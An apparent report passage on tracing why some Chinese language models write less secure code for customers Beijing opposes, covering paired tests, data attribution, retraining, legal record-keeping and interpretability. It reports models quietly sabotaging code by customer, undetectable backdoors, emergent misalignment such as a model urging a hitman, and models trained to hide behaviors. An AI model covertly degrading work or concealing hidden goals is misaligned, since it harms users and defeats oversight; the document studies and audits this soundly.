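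Newer models also show differences, but in a different pattern. Booz Allen compared prompts for a US federal agency with prompts that named no customer. With the agency prompts, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 5% and 20% for two other Chinese models, one of them DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who attributes all this to a single order from Beijing would have to explain why R1 favored American customers, Qwen3-Coder did the opposite and Kimi did neither. But the studies used different tasks and phrases, so the contrast may partly reflect their designs.

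As a useful control for refusals, Booz Allen also wrote pairs of US government tasks that differed mainly in whether the target was China or Russia. A model that refuses military work in general would refuse both versions, while a model biased toward protecting China would refuse only the China version. The company writes that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases" and accepted the Russia version. Its own chart doesn't support this, because at least one Chinese model refused no more than 8% of the China-related tasks.

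The best-controlled of the newer tests comes from Hirundo, a company that sells modified AI models. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. Automated attacks broke into 70% of the apps for a US defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Because both customers were defense contractors, an unusual or military context cannot easily explain the gap. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for neutral customers, such as a football fan club.

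*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* notes that Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial. That choice probably exaggerates the result. By November 1, 2026, no outside group appeared to have repeated the test. Hirundo concedes that it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. It found that the gaps shrank after it altered the model's weights to remove political bias, but that experiment requires more than query access.

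A model's political bias in conversation does not reliably predict bias in the code it writes. When Ozerov ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, the models typically refused less often and gave fewer pro-China answers.

### Combining the clues

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating probabilities in light of evidence. The auditor first gives each cause a prior probability, which is how likely it seemed before the tests. The next step is to estimate a likelihood for each piece of evidence, meaning the chance of seeing that evidence if the cause were the true one. For two pieces of evidence:

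P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(E₁ | cause) × P(E₂ | cause) / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the causes, so the final probabilities add up to 1. In this example, E₁ is the high flaw rate for the Islamic State and E₂ is the stronger bias in the smaller model. All the inputs are invented.

| | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
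| Likelihood of the Islamic State result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood of the smaller model's result | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihoods multiplied | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Final probability | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Model inference comes out as much more likely than the other explanations, and a court that asked only whether it was more likely than not would accept it. But small changes to the inputs can reverse that finding.

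| Change to the example | Directive | Skewed data | Model inference | Added cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order probably covered all banned groups (0.6 for the Islamic State result) | 39% | 8% | 52% | None |
| The auditor suspected an order from the start (priors of 60%, 20% and 20%) | 49% | 7% | 44% | None |
| Any unusual detail lowers quality (0.5 and 0.6, equal priors) | 18% | 8% | 48% | 26% |
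| Loyalty training had an unplanned side effect (0.8 and 0.7, equal priors) | 15% | 6% | 39% | 39% |

The change involving loyalty training matters most because it is close to CrowdStrike's own theory. The example treats the causes as alternatives, but that theory combines a directive with model inference. It predicts both pieces of evidence as well as inference alone does, so the two explanations get equal shares and neither passes 50%. More evidence of the same kind could not separate them.

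Skewed data looks like an unlikely cause throughout only because its likelihoods never changed. If R1 could easily have passed on a habit learned from poor data, the likelihood of the smaller model's result would be 0.7 for all three causes, and the probability of skewed data would rise from 10% to 21%. The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent once the cause is known. But both came from the same company and used the same tasks and grading model, so a flaw in the grading could have affected both.

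### Two investigations that found a cause

Outside researchers have sometimes explained a biased result convincingly, usually by getting data directly about the suspected cause. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science and technology. They aimed it equally at men and women, but over 20% more men than women saw it.

They then tested the likely explanations. Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, which counts against the idea that Facebook's system had learned that women ignore such advertisements. The gap in how often men and women were shown it was no larger in countries where fewer women work, which counts against the idea that the system had picked up local attitudes to working women. Advertising prices fitted the evidence better. Young women are a valuable audience, so other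 advertisers bid more to reach them, and a system trying to get the most views for the money would show the advertisement to men instead.

Lambrecht and Tucker worked without seeing Facebook's algorithm. They needed an advertiser's account, a budget, the breakdown of viewers that Facebook gives advertisers, and separate data on what it cost to reach men and women. The price data were necessary because the viewing figures alone could not show why fewer women saw the advertisement. The cause came from the bids of companies selling other things, so it doesn't fit neatly under a directive, skewed data or model inference. An auditor who considers only a fixed list of causes could miss one like this.

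Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) had much deeper access when they studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They obtained the algorithm's scores and the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, which means they had to be sicker to get the same help.

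The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the hospital used that prediction to measure need. But at the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients' care, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. To confirm the cause, the researchers trained versions of the algorithm to predict other things, and the version that predicted illness selected far more Black patients. Working with the developer, they then found that combining cost and health predictions reduced the bias by 84%.

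This was a case of skewed data, because the label the algorithm learned from understated one group's needs. Query access alone would have revealed very little. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so a paired test that changed only a patient's race would have been impossible. The researchers needed to know what the algorithm was predicting and needed medical records that showed how ill the patients were.

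### What outside tests cannot separate

Suppose an auditor ran all the tests suggested here on R1. The code was worse for every group that Beijing opposes, but normal for Nepal and the Yazidi center, and the original Llama showed no difference. These results would make poor regional code and simple distraction very unlikely. They would still fit each of these histories:

- DeepSeek ordered its staff to train the model to write bad code for these groups.
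- Someone outside the company planted bad examples in the training data.
- DeepSeek trained the model to be politically loyal, and the insecure code was an accident.

Two models with different histories can give the same answers to every prompt, in which case no one can tell them apart by querying them. Testing with the invented province would help only if the order named particular groups, because a broad order about rebels would produce the same result as an accident.

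Finding no difference doesn't rule out a directive either, so an outside test cannot prove a developer's innocence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a trigger that no practical amount of querying will find. This method is an unlikely explanation for R1, because a saboteur who used it would not choose a trigger as easy to guess as "Tibet".

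Queries also cannot show what DeepSeek's staff intended or knew when they released the model, which could decide a disparate-treatment claim. To find that out, an investigator would need the training examples, the instructions behind them or testimony from someone who was there.

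## Tracing the behavior to data and instructions

An investigator with access to the developer's records can look for the cause there instead of inferring it from the model's answers. The records that are quickest to check are a sensible place to start.

| Record, in the order to request it | What it could confirm | What it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and their change history | A directive from the company running the product | A directive in the prompt, but not one in training |
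| Fine-tuning data, and guidelines for whoever scores the answers | A directive, if a rule singles out the group, or skewed data, if the group's examples or scores are worse | A written rule or an obvious flaw at this stage |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | The stage at which the difference first appeared | Later stages as the original source |
| Data filters | A directive to remove material about a group, or skewed data as a side effect | Filtering as the reason for a shortage of good examples |
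| Internal bias tests | What the developer knew, and when | A claim that the developer knew nothing |
| Contact with regulators | A government directive | A formal order, but not informal pressure |

Because none of these records can directly confirm model inference, an investigator reaches that conclusion by finding no instruction or data flaw that would explain the difference, and ideally by reproducing the difference in a new training run.

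### Reading the records

The investigator needs every version of the system prompt, with the date of each change and the name of the person who approved it, because an earlier version may have caused the behavior even if the current one is harmless.

The investigator should look at the fine-tuning examples that mention the group and at the guidelines for scoring answers. A guideline to give separatist organizations as little help as possible would be a directive, even if it didn't mention code. If the guidelines are neutral but the graders scored answers for Uyghur customers lower, the data are skewed. The guidelines need a change history too. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a company can revise written guidelines more easily than it can collect new preference data and retrain the model that scores answers.

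Checkpoints let the investigator run the same paired test at several points in training. If the difference is missing after pretraining and appears after fine-tuning, fine-tuning either created it or brought out an association that the model already had. Outsiders can do part of this with DeepSeek's R1, because they can also download V3-Base, the pretrained model underneath it, and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3-Base with rewards alone and no example answers. If R1 shows the difference and R1-Zero does not, the likely source is the example answers or the later reward training that only R1 received. V3-Base continues text instead of following instructions, so the tester would have to present each task to it as an unfinished program.

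Filters determine which documents enter the training data. A list of banned terms that included "Uyghur" would be a deliberate choice about a group, and it could remove good code by Uyghur programmers along with political text. The data would then be skewed because of a directive. Internal bias tests rarely reveal a cause by themselves, but a dated series can show when the difference appeared, even if the developer has deleted the checkpoints.

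Chinese developers should have extensive records of contact with regulators. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The regulator also audits how models answer political questions. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that one company, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking political content. DeepSeek's correspondence with regulators could show whether the government ever asked it for anything beyond control of political content. Finding no such request would prove less than finding one, because the government leaves companies to work out much of the censorship themselves.

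### Grok's altered prompt

Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a rare case in which a company found the instruction behind its chatbot's behavior and admitted it. In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, which users noticed because they were so out of place. On May 16, xAI said that someone had altered Grok's system prompt early on May 14 (The Decoder, 2025). xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted in IT-Online).

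The behavior started suddenly, which suggested that an instruction had caused it, since retraining a model usually takes much longer than editing its prompt. Grok's replies to users also mentioned orders to treat the claim as real, but a model's description of its own prompt can be made up. Only xAI's records could show whether an instruction was the cause, and they did within about two days.

Those records showed what caused the behavior but not who was to blame. According to Neowin, xAI called the change unauthorized and did not name the person responsible, who had bypassed its review process. A company's responsibility depends on whether its managers ordered such a change or an employee disobeyed and weak controls let it through. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorized change for another incident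 in February, which makes its controls harder to defend.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised to monitor its answers around the clock. Publication makes this kind of directive easier to spot, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. It would not reveal a directive in the training data.

### Estimating the influence of one example

If the prompt is not the cause, the investigator may have to search billions of training documents. Training-data attribution is a set of methods for ranking them. The question it tries to answer is how a particular output would change if the developer removed one example and trained the model again. Retraining once for every example is impossible, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions:

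influence = g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Each g is a gradient, a list with one number for every weight in the model, measuring how the model's error on a piece of text would change if that weight changed slightly. If the output and the example have similar gradients, training on the example probably made the output more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others.

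Suppose a model had only two weights and we ignored H. If the insecure program's gradient is (2, 1) and a training example's gradient is (3, 1), the influence is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, so removing the example should make the program less likely. An example with the gradient (−1, 1) would have an influence of −1, so removing it should make the program slightly more likely.

The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error. Developers rarely train large models that far. H is also too big to calculate for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

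In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammar rule or fact. When only the model trained with those sentences got the answer right, the researchers knew the answer came from them. They then counted how many of the method's ten highest-ranked sentences were in that set.

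The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For one grammar rule, up to 86% of the top ten were the right kind of sentence. For another, the best result was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search was right every time. For facts, the best result was 35% with one training collection and 26% with another. The method may do no better on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights (R1 has 671 billion), in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

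In the Wikipedia test, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. An investigator asking why R1 left out a login check for a Uyghur customer might similarly get some texts about Uyghurs and others about login forms, but few that connect the two. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to "unwarranted blame", so a high score is a reason to examine a document but a weak basis for suing whoever supplied it.

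### Retraining without the suspect data

The strongest test is to remove the suspect data, retrain the model and see whether the behavior disappears. Researchers also use retraining to judge attribution methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common measure of how well a method's scores predict the behavior of models retrained on random parts of the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

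Retraining can also show that the most obvious training data is only part of the cause. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The share of facts the model knew fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% with one collection, and from 20.5% to 17.3% with the other. Deleting all the bad code connected with Tibet might therefore leave much of R1's behavior unchanged, even if that code had contributed to it.

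The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in small models, used about 5,700 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) to check attribution by retraining. DeepSeek has reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours. No court is likely to order a company to repeat that, but repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less computing. An investigator should therefore first use checkpoints to find the training stage where the behavior appeared, then repeat that stage with and without the suspect examples.

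For R1, this would mean fine-tuning several copies of the model with the political examples and several with neutral examples of the same length. If only the first set produced the insecure code, the political examples would be the cause. The result would still not show whether DeepSeek intended the insecure code.

### Swapping fine-tuning data between models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared pretraining and fine-tuning as sources of bias without repeating the pretraining. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and an instruction dataset associated with each, then fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset. If a bias comes from the instruction data, the two models should show similar biases after training on the same dataset. If it comes from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern of bias whichever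 dataset it is trained on.

The researchers ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 12 models, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Most are errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality", but they also include stereotyping. The models grouped more clearly by pretraining (0.104) than by instruction data (0.028), on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfectly separate groups. The same pattern appeared in Llama and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned.

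This is evidence that developers can inherit a bias from a pretrained model and fail to remove it. But a score of 0.104 is low, so pretraining was far from a full explanation. The instruction data were also general-purpose, not designed to change the models' attitudes toward a group. Loyalty training might have a much stronger effect. Some biases also varied a lot between random seeds, so a single retraining run is not enough to show whether a dataset caused a bias.

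DeepSeek has already done part of such an experiment by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. *R1dacted* (2025) found political refusals among these smaller models, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. An investigator could test all six, and the models DeepSeek started from, for insecure code to see whether the bias passed into both families.

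### Broad harm from narrow training

CrowdStrike theorizes that political training accidentally made R1 write worse code. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning can have side effects at least as strange. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned violence or politics. Afterward, the model gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. It suggested that someone tired of her husband hire a hitman, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

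In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. From these results, Betley and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the examples. In their view, an assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code looks malicious, and the model learns to be malicious in general. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger word was present, which resembles a model that writes worse code when the prompt contains "Uyghurs".

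Later work suggests the effect is real but less common than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1, a close relative of R1. They also point out that the 20% figure came from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that details as minor as the length of the training answers could change the results.

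Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several rival explanations, including a hidden "persona" that training strengthens and the intention that the data imply. Researchers also disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Betley and colleagues doubted it, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that it usually did. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, they could stop before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. If they are right, testing checkpoints during training gives a developer a practical way to avoid harm that it may miss if it tests only the finished model.

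These experiments support CrowdStrike's theory only by analogy. They found that bad code led to bad attitudes, but the theory requires the reverse, that political attitudes lead to bad code for particular customers. To test this directly, researchers could give an ordinary model loyalty training that never mentions programming, then run CrowdStrike's prompts on it.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

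An investigator who reads every fine-tuning example may still miss the cause. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences so that only numbers and punctuation remained, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

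Dangerous traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When the teacher was a model with emergent misalignment, students trained on numbers it generated gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school math problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Preferences for animals and trees also passed through computer code.

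The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why. If both models start with the same weights and the teacher has changed slightly, a small step toward imitating the teacher on any subject will almost always move the student in a similar direction. Neither a person nor an unrelated model could read a message about owls in the numbers.

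Follow-up studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight more kinds of task. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model learned from paraphrases of ordinary text, but only two of five traits passed on strongly and one did not pass on at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Most of this work concerns animal preferences, although *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) applies the method to stereotypes about race, gender and religion.

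Auditors do not yet have a dependable way to find these signals. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution cannot do so reliably. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that gradients can reveal some of the signals, at least when researchers created the teacher's bias by adjusting its internal activity. For now, the best protection is a record of which model generated each piece of training data.

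That record would matter a great deal for R1. DeepSeek produced much of R1's fine-tuning data with earlier models built on the same base, so those models could have passed on a trait that no reader of the data would notice. The smaller Llama version has a base unrelated to R1's, so it probably picked up its bias from something visible in R1's answers, such as worse code or remarks about sensitive groups, which an investigator has a realistic chance of finding.

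### Why clean records do not clear a developer

A developer might show that it never told anyone to disadvantage Uyghurs and that its fine-tuning data contain nothing hostile to them. That would be good evidence against both a directive and obviously skewed data, but it would not show that the training was harmless. Betley and colleagues' model recommended murder although they never told it to, and the numbers that made Cloud and colleagues' student models dangerous looked ordinary.

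The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Finding a guideline hostile to Falun Gong would explain the refusals, but it would not prove that the guideline caused the insecure code. In both situations, testing checkpoints and repeating the training would provide stronger evidence.

The research also affects what a developer should have foreseen. Betley's team first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, a month after R1's release, so a company that fine-tunes a model today cannot claim that such side effects are unknown.

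### Where censorship in Chinese models comes from

Chinese models' refusals and pro-government answers raise the same question of origin, and researchers have studied them far more than insecure code. The models may have learned from an internet that the government had already censored, or companies may have added the censorship later.

Training data can change a model's attitude. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training collection for text that matched articles the state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or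 news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still miss most of them.

The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American model, additional pretraining on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics, and a random sample of web pages. All three made its answers in Chinese more favorable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. This bias can arise without anyone ordering a developer to produce it, and Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models in this way mostly by accident.

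Refusals seem to come mainly from later intervention rather than from censored training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared how much refusals varied with the language of the question and with whether the company was Chinese. If censored data were the main cause, language should matter most, because the Chinese-language internet is censored. Language did matter, but much less than whether the company was Chinese. The differences between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, released before China's AI rules took effect in August 2023, refused much less often than later Chinese models, but it also came from an academic background. The study does not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals.

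*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a model, GLM-Z1, that accurately answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, though it plainly had the information. Chinese models in the study also refused even neutral questions about a banned topic, while Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording became more extreme. The Chinese models' refusals look more like the result of a rule about the topic than of general caution.

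R1 has probably been through both processes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that people have removed many of its political refusals by fine-tuning it on factual answers, without much loss of reasoning ability. This shows that fine-tuning can control the refusals but doesn't prove that it created them. None of this research measured code security, so an investigator who proves that DeepSeek added censorship still has to connect the censorship to the code.

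### Which records the law requires

An investigator can use these records only if the developer kept them. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how people labeled and cleaned them, and include signed and dated reports of test results. Both the provider and the employer using the system must normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for hiring and similar uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

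Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document the training process, the main design choices, the sources and filtering of the data, and their methods for detecting bias. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but a customer or rejected applicant has no direct right to it. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too general to identify individual examples.

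Most of these requirements may not apply to R1. DeepSeek has until August 2, 2027 to comply because R1 was already on the market. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation requirement unless they pose "systemic risk", though DeepSeek would still have to publish the summary. Even the full rules do not expressly require a developer to keep every checkpoint or every version of its scoring guidelines. If a company deletes those before anyone threatens to sue, a court will rarely draw an adverse inference from the loss.

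The United States has no comparable general law. Federal procurement rules come closest, but they apply only to companies that sell language models to the government. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires agencies to obtain basic documents from the seller, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model or its data. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts, details of training after pretraining, and bias test results.

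The executive order also directs agencies, where practicable, to avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data. Its terms cover disclosure to government buyers and do not require developers to preserve fine-tuning data for future lawsuits. A private company that wants access to such records has to negotiate for it in the contract.

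## Looking inside the model: what interpretability can show

When a developer's records are unavailable, an investigator can sometimes study the model itself. Interpretability is a group of methods for finding out which internal representations and computations produce a model's output. Most of these methods require the model's weights. Anyone can download R1's weights, but a claimant needs the company's cooperation or a court order to examine a private model.

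A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it converts every word or part of a word into a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's smaller models, each list has 4,096 numbers. Many concepts correspond to a direction, a consistent pattern of higher and lower numbers. If the activations for prompts about Uyghurs always differ in the same way from those for otherwise identical prompts, that difference is the model's direction for Uyghurs.

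Finding this direction doesn't prove discrimination, because a model has to represent the word "Uyghurs" to process the prompt. A recruiter may likewise learn an applicant's sex from her name without holding it against her. The legal question is whether the model uses the trait, meaning that its output would change if the representation of the trait changed.

| Method | What the expert does | What it can show |
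|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to read the trait from the activations | The trait is present |
| Intervention | Removes or adds the trait's direction and reruns the model | The trait affects the output |
| Model comparison | Looks for differences between two models' activations | What training changed, or what one model has and another lacks |
| Activation-to-text tool | Has another model describe the activations in words | Ideas to test by intervention |

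### Probes: is the trait present?

To build a probe, the expert writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait, runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. The probe is a classifier that learns a weight for each activation so that the weighted total is high for one group and low for the other. The expert then tests the probe on new prompts.

A probe's accuracy is meaningless if it is measured only on the prompts used to train it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* trained probes on nine models, using 24 prompts about politically sensitive topics in China and 24 neutral ones. The probes were 100% accurate on these training prompts in every model. But in Qwen3-8B, a probe that separated food from technology also reached 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 4,096 numbers per prompt and only 48 prompts, a classifier can fit any labels.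 On prompts left out of the training, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, which is chance, while those trained on the true labels scored between 73% and 100%.

Even a good probe shows only that the trait is present. Probes could detect sensitive topics in Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, but it refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and only 6.2% in Chinese.

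Probes are most useful when the prompt does not state the trait, because they can then support a claim of proxy discrimination. An expert could train a probe on applicants' names and run it on résumés that list a college but no name. If the probe detects race, the model is inferring race from the college. The claimant would still have to show that the model used the inference.

### Interventions: does the trait change the output?

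To test whether a model uses a trait, an expert leaves the prompt alone and edits the activations while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this for race and gender in hiring:

1. They ran the model on short artificial scenarios about people of each group and averaged the activations at every layer.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's to get the direction for the trait, and rescaled it.
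3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint.

The edit in the last step is:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u − b) × u

Here u is the race direction, with a length of 1. The dot product of the old activation and u measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose Black applicants average 3 on the race direction and White applicants average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit sets every applicant's value on that direction to 1 and changes nothing else in the activations.

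Karvonen and Marks changed the names on just over 100 real résumés. With a simple prompt that told the models not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the employer's name, location and company culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female applicants. In the four models whose weights were public, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

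This is good evidence that the models were using race and gender. The directions came from a separate set of scenarios, so the researchers had not fitted them to the résumés. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group. Models favored applicants linked to two historically Black colleges over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, and the edit, using a race direction learned from other text, removed most of that gap. In a disparate impact case, a claimant might offer the same edit as a less discriminatory alternative, but she would also need to show that the edited model still picked good employees, which a general knowledge test does not measure.

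An edit can also change the output by disrupting the model. To check for this, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* removed unrelated directions, such as one for formality. In Qwen3-8B, this changed the refusal rate by at most 2.8 points. The prompts used to find the political direction mattered much more. Removing a direction based on questions about Tiananmen could eliminate refusals on that subject, but removing one based on eight topics reduced refusals across a larger set only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

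The expert also has to read the edited answers, because counting refusals alone can miss damage done by the edit. After the Tiananmen edit, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor. The edit had removed some of the model's knowledge along with the censorship.

The expert could use ordinary text to find the direction in R1's activations that represents Uyghurs, then remove it while R1 writes code for the Uyghur prompts. The expert could also add that direction while R1 writes code for prompts that name no customer. If security flaws became rarer in the first test and more common in the second, R1's representation of Uyghurs would be causing them. The nearest published example appears to be Hirundo's edit of a small Qwen3-Coder model to remove political bias.

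### Comparing two models

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even without the training data. An expert runs both versions on the same text, subtracts one set of activations from the other and examines what the difference represents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that simple tools could identify the subject when the fine-tuning covered a narrow area. An expert could compare R1 with its pretrained base, V3-Base, but DeepSeek changed much more than one narrow behavior between the two, so any political training would be one difference among many.

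Models with different designs are harder to compare because their activations do not correspond directly. To compare two such models, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a dictionary of features on 100 million pairs of activations. A feature is a pattern that tends to appear with a particular subject or behavior. They reserved some features for each model and had the two share the rest. They used automated descriptions to pick out worrying features, then amplified or suppressed these to see whether the models' answers changed.

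A comparison of Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B revealed a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had. Suppressing it let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it made Qwen produce propaganda. Only Llama had a feature for claims of American superiority. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the tool, while some narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three.

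Most of the features that the tool assigned to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behavior. One of Qwen's features responded to text about Falun Gong, but amplifying or suppressing it had no consistent effect. The feature showed only that the text was about Falun Gong, though a lawyer who saw only its label might think it proved discrimination.

The researchers also found a party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base on text from a later version of R1, so the feature could have come from either company. The AI company Anthropic's summary of the research, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), states that the method does not determine a feature's origin. The developer might have trained it in deliberately, or it might have emerged from the data by accident.

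### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. With an activation oracle, an expert gives a second model the activations from one word and asks what they represent. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using a method it calls natural language autoencoders.

These descriptions are risky as evidence because a judge can read them easily, but they may reflect associations learned by the model that writes them. If that model associates Uyghurs with persecution, it may mention persecution even when R1's activations contain nothing about it. An expert should treat each description as a hypothesis and test it with an intervention.

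Anthropic says techniques like this make it easier to detect unsafe behavior and dishonest reasoning. A tool can raise many false alarms and still be useful for that, because someone can check each one. A court needs more certainty to decide who must pay damages.

### How often do auditors find a planted behavior?

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a behavior in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of a Llama model. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it.

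The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

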